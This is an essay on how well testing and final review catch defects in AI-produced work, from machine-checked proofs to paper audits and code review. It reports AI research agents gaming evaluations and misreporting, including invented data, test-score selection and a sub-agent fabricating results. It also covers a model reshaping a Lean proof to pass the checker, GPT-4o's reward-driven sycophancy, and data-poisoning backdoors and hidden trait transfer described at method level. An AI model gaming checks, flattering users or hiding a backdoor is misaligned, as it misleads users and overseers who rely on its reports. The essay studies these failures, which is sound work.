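A clean test record is weak evidence that a system will run without failure for a period much longer than the test. Suppose an assessor initially treats all failure rates as equally plausible. After *t* hours without a failure, Bayes' rule gives a *t*/(*t* + *s*) chance of another *s* hours without one. A thousand clean hours therefore give an even chance of a thousand more, but only about a 0.1% chance of a million more. An assessor who starts out more confident in the system will calculate a higher chance, but the extra confidence has to come from evidence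 other than the test.

Later researchers have mostly tried to work within this limit. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, strongly recommends statistical testing for software at its highest safety level, while acknowledging that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Ladkin (2005) argues that engineers should stop claiming ultra-low failure rates that they cannot demonstrate.

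Another response is to include expert judgement and account for the doubt in it. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) examines an expert's claim about a system's probability of failure, along with the expert's stated confidence in that claim. Suppose the expert is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses. If nothing limits how unreliable the system could be when the expert is wrong, the most cautious assumption is that it would always fail in that case. The overall chance of failure on the next use could then be as high as about 1%, almost all of it due to the expert's doubt. The claim becomes stronger only if other evidence reduces the doubt or limits how unreliable the system could be.

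Testing can still support more modest claims. An organisation that can tolerate defects in 1% of its reports can realistically check several hundred of them. The limit matters when a single failure would be disastrous, or when a pipeline runs so often that even a tiny failure rate causes many failures.

### The case for reviewing the finished product

Final-output review can find faults that exist only in the combined result. Suppose one stage extracts a company's revenue for the year ending in June and another extracts its costs for the calendar year. Each figure matches its source and the arithmetic is correct, but the resulting profit margin combines two different periods. Checking each figure separately would not reveal the mismatch, but a reviewer who sees both dates in the finished report could spot it. The scientific imaging programs failed in a similar way, because their functions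 were individually correct but did not fit together.

The final reviewer can also read the document as its user will. She may notice that a report with no false sentences has three paragraphs on a minor point but only one mention of a debt repayment due soon. This kind of check, called validation, is difficult to do before the whole document exists.

A stage check usually looks for faults that its designer anticipated, such as a figure that does not match the filing. A good final reviewer can react to anything that seems wrong, including faults from a stage that nobody thought to check, so final review is worth keeping even in a pipeline with many stage checks. This ability justifies relying on final review alone only when the finished product contains enough information to show whether it is sound.

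### Results that carry their own proof

Some mathematics meets this condition. Lean is a programming language in which an author can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. If the proof relies on a false intermediate claim, the check fails, no matter which stage introduced the error. If the check passes, a reader can accept the formal theorem without knowing how anyone found the proof. The check catches close to 100% of logical errors, and the main limit is possible faults in the checking program.

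On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had largely produced. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and come from an evaluation on about 4,000 problems. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have Lean proofs.

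OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. A Lean version of the argument with the sign error would have failed the check. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and the changes included repaired proofs and corrected statements. These 17 manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release, but that figure covers only problems found within a day, so it is not an estimate of the defect rate.

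According to Infobae, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the results that have no Lean proof. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help outsiders judge the manuscripts that have no formal proof. To use Bayes' rule to estimate how likely those manuscripts are to be correct, an outsider would need to know how often the model produced wrong proofs and how many of these OpenAI removed through selection. The published manuscripts alone do not contain that information.

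Final review of proofs written in ordinary prose still depends on experts. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI shared its attempts at ten research-level problems and acknowledged that their correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports that expert feedback supported at least five of the attempts, but that one OpenAI had been confident in turned out to be wrong.

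Expert review is also slow, and poor writing can make it impossible. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recalls that a senior colleague tried to read one of the October manuscripts, about one of his favourite problems, and found it unintelligible. In Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Alex Townsend of Cornell University argues that OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first.

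### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

A successful check establishes the theorem exactly as it appears in Lean, so someone must still confirm that this is the theorem the author meant. A mistake in the formal statement can make it trivial. For example, Lean would accept a proof that every whole number that is both even and odd is the sum of two primes, because no such number exists. In a longer theorem, a contradiction between two technical assumptions would be much harder to spot. They must also confirm that the proof adds no axioms and does not use "sorry", Lean's keyword for a missing proof. Confirming these things is still far less work than checking every step by hand.

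The written proof can also differ from the one that the computer checked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof of a true theorem, which states that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 when *x* is 0, although the original expression equals 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model instead produced a valid proof with the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), which passed the check while the written proof remained wrong.

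Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written and Lean proofs in OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid motion. One estimate in the written proof limits the size of a function using four additional derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean version needs five and is therefore weaker. A second estimate has a different bound in Lean and a substantially different proof. They conclude that the Lean proof does not establish that the written proof is right, but they do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks that the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

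Bastounis and colleagues explain how this can happen when a model revises its Lean proof until the checker accepts it. The checker tests whether the Lean proof establishes the theorem, not whether it follows the written argument. If the written argument is wrong, the model can get a proof accepted only by using a different argument. The model is again optimising for approval, although here approval still guarantees something valuable, that the formal theorem is true.

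They also argue that no computer program could translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving all possible ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result covers all possible texts, so it does not prevent a person from checking a particular translation. *Unit* (2026), which describes a program for checking formal proofs, suggests matching each named idea in the text to one formal definition and each step to one formal declaration, so that a reader could compare the two versions piece by piece. An idea and its formal definition could still share a name but differ in meaning.

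A financial report cannot contain its own proof in this way, because whether it is true depends on facts outside the document, such as the costs in Boeing's filing.

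## How often reviewers catch defects in finished work

The value of a final approval depends on how often the reviewer catches defects. Researchers usually measure this by planting known errors in finished work. Measured catch rates for a single reviewer, human or automated, range from under 3% to about 80%, depending on the reviewer and whether the finished document contains any sign of the defect.

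### Four suspected faults in AI-written research

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that can complete a machine-learning project without human help. It looked for four faults: choosing easy test datasets, letting test data into training, reporting only the most flattering measure of accuracy, and selecting experiments by their test scores.

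The language models in these systems might have seen any public dataset during training, so a good result could have come from memory. Luo and colleagues avoided this by inventing a task. Each item is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether its correct label is "accept" or "reject". For example, a rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth shape.

To test how the systems choose datasets, researchers gave each one 20 versions of the task under random names, along with the best previous score on each, and asked it to pick four. The AI Scientist v2 made 47.1% of its picks from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when it did not see the previous scores. Agent Laboratory did not favour easy datasets, but in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice, it took the first four on the list. A reader of either system's paper would see the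 names of the four datasets but not how the system chose them.

To check for leaked test labels, Luo and colleagues mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test items. A system that had learned the rule perfectly would then score about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that it had seen the labels. They found no sign of this in 20 runs of each system, although the method could miss a leak in the many runs that scored near 50%.

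Some scores exceeded the ceiling for a different reason. The AI Scientist v2 scored 100% in three runs, but in those runs and two others it had replaced the supplied data with a smaller sample or invented data. Agent Laboratory used a smaller sample once and invented data once. Neither resulting paper disclosed the change, and the papers from The AI Scientist v2 sometimes omitted it too.

For the third fault, the systems received two equally valid measures of accuracy, and the wrong labels lowered the score on one of them. Luo and colleagues found no evidence that either system favored the measure with the higher score. Agent Laboratory was sensitive to the order of the instructions. When the shape-based measure came first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it gave the lower score. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40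 runs and used others instead.

The evidence for the fourth fault was strong. Both systems score several experiments to decide which to develop further or report. Validation data is meant for choosing between models, while test data should be used only for the final measurement. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments that ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test data, then reversed the test scores and left everything else unchanged. The share of trials in which Agent Laboratory chose the experiment with the best training and validation results fell from 78.5% to 43.5%. For The AI Scientist v2, it fell from 82.0% to 31.5%. After the reversal, that system chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results in 49.0% of trials, up from none.

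Choosing the highest of several test scores favours lucky results as well as good ones, so the reported score is likely to be too high. A reader cannot correct for this if the paper leaves out the other experiments.

### The same audit with and without the trace

Luo and colleagues then measured how well an automated auditor could find these faults. For each fault, they assembled 200 projects from the two systems, half with the fault and half without, for 800 in total. Some faults were rare or absent in the systems' real output, so the researchers added those by hand. For example, they edited a project's code so that the training data included the test data, and changed the trace (the stored record of the run) to match.

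The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller and now older models. It judged the projects first with only the paper, then with the paper, the trace and the code. Both times, its instructions described the fault to look for.

| Fault | Catch rate, paper only | False-alarm rate, paper only | Catch rate, with trace and code | False-alarm rate, with trace and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
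| Easy datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Test data in training | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection by test score | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47.0% | 44.3% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

The auditor was right about 51% of the projects when it had only the paper, barely better than chance, and about 74% when it also had the trace and code. A pass based on the paper alone multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.95, so it is almost no evidence that a project is sound. A pass based on the full record multiplies those odds by 0.31.

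Luo and colleagues also report F1, the harmonic mean of the catch rate and precision (the share of flagged items that are defective). F1 is low if either is low. With the trace and code, the auditor caught 78.3% of faulty projects and about 72% of its flags were correct, for an F1 of 0.75. With only the paper, F1 was 0.48. An auditor that flagged every project would score 0.67 on this sample, because half the projects were faulty.

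The 74% would not hold for a collection with few faulty projects. If 5% of projects had a fault, an auditor with the same catch and false-alarm rates would flag 324 of every 1,000 projects, and only about 12% of those flags would be correct. The faults inserted by hand may also be easier to find than natural ones. The comparison does not separate the benefit of the trace from that of the code. A stronger model would probably do better, at least with the full record.

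### Planted errors and human reviewers

Human reviewers miss most planted errors even when the manuscript contains the evidence. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later critique of peer review, between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each of three papers, which each had nine major and five minor errors. On average, they found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper (29%) and 3.0 in the third (33%).

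The error reviewers noticed most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection reported it, compared with under 40% of the other reviewers.

An older experiment had a similar result. Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper in 1998, and no reviewer spotted more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. Training seems to help only a little. Short training packages had a slight effect in a randomised trial by Schroter and colleagues, and a review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, concluded that training may slightly improve how well reviewers detect errors.

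These studies measure the share of errors caught, whereas the catch rate in the worked example is the share of defective reports caught. A reviewer who finds three of nine major errors may still correctly reject the paper. If she had an independent 30% chance of finding each error, she would find at least one of the nine in 96% of cases. If the paper had only one error, she would find it in 30% of cases. Most defective reports in the worked example contain exactly one defect, so the rate per error is more relevant to them.

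### Planted errors and AI reviewers

The best AI reviewers now find most planted errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had general-purpose models and two commercial review tools check the papers. GPT-5.5 found 71 errors, the most of any system, and the weakest tool found 30. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted 177 errors in astrophysics papers and 180 in machine-learning papers. The best systems found 70.6% of the astrophysics errors and 81.1% of the machine-learning errors, while two open models built for reviewing machine-learning papers found under 3%. Almost every system found blatant errors more easily than subtle ones.

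These figures do not show that AI reviewers are twice as good as the *BMJ*'s, because the papers and errors were different and Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 found 71 errors but made 512 comments on the ten papers. Many of the other comments may have been valid criticisms of the original papers, but someone would have to read about 51 comments per paper to find out. An AI reviewer that comments on everything can have a high catch rate and still be of little help to the person deciding whether to accept the work.

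In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged 81.8% of the points raised by AI reviewers but not by human reviewers to be correct, which suggests that the human reviewers missed many valid criticisms. However, a correct criticism does not necessarily identify a defect that makes the paper wrong.

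Together, the systems found 93 of Litvak's 100 errors. The seven they missed were omissions, where he had deleted information instead of changing it. In one of these, he removed a paper's statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, along with the details of their preregistration (a plan filed before the study). Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported the best one.

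A careful reviewer could have asked, because psychology papers often include such a statement. A missing fact is much harder to notice when readers have no reason to expect it, as with the invented datasets in Luo and colleagues' experiments. Litvak checked only some of the planted errors by hand and used a model to match reviewers' comments to those errors, so small differences between systems may not be meaningful.

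### Defects in published papers

Published research contains many errors that reviewers failed to catch or correct. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) compiles 22 reviews, covering 17 fields that use machine learning for prediction, that found data leakage in a total of 294 papers. Data leakage gives a model information during training or testing that it would not have in real use, which usually makes its performance look better than it is. For example, one model for predicting high blood pressure received data on whether the patient took drugs for the condition.

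Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars. Several papers in leading political science journals had claimed that complex machine-learning models predicted them much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Every such paper in their review had leakage, and after they corrected it, the complex models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression.

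The figure of 294 is a lower bound. Kapoor and Narayanan did not search every field, and most of the 22 reviews examined only the text of the papers, so they would have missed errors visible only in the code. The survey shows that leakage often escapes review, but it does not give a catch rate because nobody knows how many papers with leakage the original reviewers rejected.

Reviewers also miss errors that a reader can identify from the text. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), one copy of GPT-5 searched papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal for objective mistakes, such as wrong calculations and contradictions, and a second copy removed likely false alarms. People then checked 316 flagged mistakes in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, more than four per paper. Some of these may be minor, since the system suggested corrections for problems such as mislabelled figures and wrong references,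 which would not make a paper's conclusion wrong.

### Code review at twice the volume

A reviewer's catch rate also depends on how much work she has to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. Output meant the number of merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, and merging it makes the change part of the program.

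The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from an average of 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle on average.

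| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Despite this, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo an earlier change) declined slightly. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. Like any approval rate, the merge rate is weak evidence about quality.

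Flat revert rates also do not show whether quality held. Developers revert a faulty change only if someone notices the fault and they decide to undo the change instead of repairing it. Suppose 2% of changes are defective and developers notice and revert half of them, so 1% of all changes are reverted. If the defect rate doubled to 4% but developers noticed and reverted only a quarter of the defective changes, the revert rate would still be 1%. Less human review could plausibly both raise the defect rate and lower the share of defective changes that developers notice and revert.

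Developers may also fix a defect with a new pull request, which does not count as a revert. At this company, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. They found that within one or two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but these measures would all miss defects that take months to appear and code that is hard to maintain.

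Automated tests do not fully replace the missing human review. A test covers only the inputs its author chose, so a change can pass every test and still be wrong. For example, new billing code might handle every tested payment correctly but fail on refunds because nobody tested a negative amount. Code that gives the right answers can still be unsuitable to merge, for instance because it duplicates an existing function or solves a different problem from the one the user reported.

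### Automation bias and lack of time

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when available information contradicts it. In code review, a developer might see that an AI tool has raised no objections and approve the change without reading it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer's approvals without comment roughly doubled, while reviews with comments stayed at about three a month.

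This pattern is consistent with automation bias, but reviewers might also have had too little time or judged many of the changes low-risk. An experiment could separate these explanations by planting the same defects in code with and without an AI tool's approval and giving reviewers equal time for both.

The company's records also suggest that reviewers were not especially lenient towards AI-written code. After adjusting for size, changes labelled as AI-written were about as likely to receive a human review as other changes by the same author in the same month. They also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging.

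Studies of other organisations are similarly mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use received a human review, and the median gap between these and pull requests with AI use was 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very active contributors may have caused it. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people had written with AI were closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got such pull requests approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

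### Reviewers who had already studied the question

Expert reviewers can reject poor AI-written work decisively when they know the subject well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

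Both papers failed clearly, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had completed the engineering and produced some interesting minor findings, but the reviewers found the experiments poorly justified and the writing very hard to follow. In one paper, the agent tested a few signals for detecting a change in data, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal of that kind existed, which reviewer Viet Nguyen called a "huge leap".

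The reviewers had several advantages over ordinary peer reviewers. They had spent months on the same question, so they knew which approaches were promising and what a substantial answer would look like. They also knew that an AI agent had written the paper, and they could spend much longer on it than the few hours a conference reviewer might have. NeurIPS does not expect its reviewers to verify every line. When it had two committees assess the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

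AI-written papers have had less trouble passing blind review. Kirgis and colleagues note that one of three papers by The AI Scientist v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a 2025 workshop. This does not show that the paper was defective. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones, so the number of published successes is weak evidence of how often a system produces sound work.

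Two rejections are too few to establish a high catch rate, since even a reviewer who caught only 22% of defective papers would have about a 5% chance of catching both. The experiment also included no sound AI-written paper, so it cannot provide a false-alarm rate. The reviewers may have been harsher because they knew the author was an AI agent or because they preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and have released the full reviews.

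The main weaknesses of these papers were also visible in the text. The agents' own AI reviewers identified many of them, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Other problems were not visible in the final papers. Kirgis and colleagues examined the agents' logs and found five cases in which a sub-agent had invented or misrepresented results. The main agent, which was instructed to check its sub-agents' work, had discovered all five before the final draft.

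## Training and testing defects that a model's final scores do not show

The scores a developer publishes for a new model can hide earlier problems, as a finished paper can. Developers collect text and train a model to predict it (pretraining). They then adjust the model with further examples (fine-tuning) and with a reward, a score that training pushes the model to increase. Finally, they evaluate the model, release it and run it on servers for users. The pre-release evaluation is this pipeline's final-output review. It relies heavily on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems), and a defect from an earlier stage can leave benchmark scores unchanged or even raise them.

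In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) listed nine such problems, from poisoned web data to uncertainty about which version of a model produced a result. They checked 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security for these problems. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the problems present.

Evertz and colleagues also found that F1 rose by about 0.08 to 0.11 when they put 20% of the test data into the fine-tuning data. About 49% of the vulnerable functions in their data were longer than 512 tokens, a common limit on a model's input. If a program cuts these functions to fit, it may remove the lines that contain the vulnerability, and the score is then a poor measure of whether the model can recognise one.

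### Poisoned documents

Data poisoning means adding material to a model's training data to change how it behaves. The aim is often a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. An evaluator who does not know the trigger is unlikely to include it in a test.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data to poison a model, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough. The researchers came mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

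The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and gave larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents designed to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. They also tried some variations in the amount of clean text and ran each combination three times, which produced 72 models.

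The backdoor did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the dataset. In one experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples produced a backdoor that worked more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

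Reading a sample of the data is unlikely to reveal so few documents. The largest models trained on 260 billion tokens, which would be 260 million documents if each had 1,000 tokens. Someone who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing any of the 250, and would have to read about 3 million for a 95% chance. A program can screen the whole dataset, but its designer has to know what to look for. Gibberish is easy to flag, but a poisoned document written in ordinary prose could be much harder to detect.

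Benchmarks may not reveal a backdoor either. In a separate experiment, Souly and colleagues gave Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Its scores on eight standard benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point.

The study does not show that such an attack would succeed against a released model. It tested simple backdoors in fairly small models, and developers fine-tune their models extensively before release. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models to answer German questions in English, the backdoor's success rate fell to almost zero in Pythia and below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, this training directly opposed the backdoor's behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning might be less effective against a behaviour the developer has not thought of, and earlier studies differ on how well backdoors survive it.

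### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers also train models on text written by other models. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), later published in *Nature* under another title, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that this text can pass on a trait even when its content is unrelated to it. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then filtered out any references to the trait and used the sequences to fine-tune a "student", another copy of the same original model.

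*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student then chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model. Cloud and colleagues also fine-tuned teachers to behave harmfully, and these teachers passed on that behaviour even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences could also carry a preference. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. A judge model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning. A student model trained on the remaining text named dolphins as its favourite 19.1 percentage points more often than a student trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. When the sentences criticised dolphins, the gap was still 18.1 points. The effect was strong for only two of the five animals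 tested and was not statistically significant for owls.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the number experiment. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers about politicians, compared with 0.06% for the control. The effect was smaller in Gemma and almost absent in Ministral, and for some animals the student's preference fell.

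In another test, a simple statistical classifier could barely separate number sequences written with a preference from those written without one. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. A better classifier might find a difference, but a person reading the numbers would probably see nothing unusual.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model with fewer computing resources by training a small addition to it and leaving its original parameters unchanged. In their experiments, the effect varied with the size of this addition and disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters.

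Transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's message. One student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in fine-tuning, but in only 12.9% when there was no system prompt. Transfer is therefore less likely to matter in general use, but an evaluator could miss a trait by testing with a different system prompt from the one used in deployment.

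More complex traits can also pass through unrelated data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. In another experiment, students trained on numbers from a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

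In both experiments, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for possible next tokens, which contain more information than the numbers alone. The students remained weaker than their teachers, and all trained with LoRA, so the results do not answer Nief and colleagues' objection. Dubiński and colleagues describe their results as proof that such transfer can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does.

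In Cloud and colleagues' work, the owl preference passed only between models built from the same original model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites later work in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects. Gisler and colleagues note that the text in that later work still contained associations with the trait, which a content filter could find.

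### A reward that favoured agreement

A model can also acquire a defect from its reward. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed review. OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Testing the changes one at a time could not have shown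 how they would combine.

Before release, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence:

| Check | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of questions | Generally good results, but no pre-release test measured sycophancy |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style |

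OpenAI had to decide whether the experts' impressions alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It launched the update, mainly because the users in the trial had responded well.

That trial was weaker evidence than it looked because its results included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the training had just used as a reward. As with any pipeline tuned to its reviewer, better ratings could mean more useful answers or just more flattering ones. The experts' judgement was less precise but did not rely on user approval. How much weight their judgement deserved depends partly on how often experts have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be fine, and OpenAI gives no figures on this.

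By Sunday, April 27, two days after the release, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began the rollback, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a few days of exposure could affect many conversations.

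OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and let some users opt in to trying new models early. It also committed to blocking launches over problems including those with hallucination, deception or personality, even if user trials look good and the only evidence is indirect or based on testers' impressions. It had previously used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block releases. The new policy gives testers' impressions more weight, but someone must still decide when an impression is serious enough to block a launch.

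### Faults that appear after release

A model can pass its evaluation and then give worse answers because of a fault in the software that runs it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that overlapped in August and September of that year.

A routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers that Anthropic had configured for much longer inputs. Starting on August 5, it affected 0.8% of requests. After a routine change on August 29 to how the system distributed requests, the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one misrouted message. Some had many, because the system tended to send a person's follow-up requests to the same wrong server.

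A separate configuration error sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A person who asked a question in English might see Thai or Chinese characters in the answer, or obvious syntax errors in code.

An earlier workaround had hidden the remaining fault. In December 2024, engineers found that the system occasionally dropped the most probable next token, and they added the workaround. In August 2025, they removed it because they believed they had fixed the cause. This exposed a deeper bug, in which a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the bug's behavior could change when engineers turned on debugging tools.

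Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, makes spot checks, and first releases changes to a small group of users. These checks did not reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary by chance.

Random variation in a benchmark score can easily hide a rare fault. Suppose a model solves 80% of a 500-question benchmark on average. The standard error of its score is about 1.8 percentage points. A fault that ruins the answers to 0.8% of requests would lower the expected score by only about 0.6 points. The fault would not affect the score at all unless the evaluation ran on the faulty servers.

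Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their reports apart from normal variation in feedback. The faults produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, and privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could examine. Anthropic began investigating in late August. It has since developed more sensitive evaluations, added tests for unexpected characters and switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens. It also said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

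### Faults in the test itself

Sometimes the defect is in the test rather than the model. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, measures how well a model repairs bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the unrepaired code, and a program then runs hidden tests on the model's repair. Some tests check that the bug is gone, and others check that the rest of the code still works. The model gets credit only if its repair passes them all. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from an earlier version and keeping 500.

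Many faulty tests survived the screening. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a review of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had repeatedly failed to solve over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found that at least 59.4% of the problems had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions.

This percentage applies only to the 138 audited problems, which OpenAI chose from the benchmark's 500 because the model often failed them. Tests that reject correct solutions cause failures, so they should be more common in this group than in the full set. The audit found faults in about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set. The true share could be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362 problems.

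A test that is too strict makes a model's score too low. For example, it might require a function to have a particular name that the bug report never mentions, and so reject a repair that works under another name. A score that is too low can create a safety problem, because developers also use benchmarks to judge whether a model has dangerous capabilities. OpenAI describes tracking progress in software engineering as an important part of its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks.

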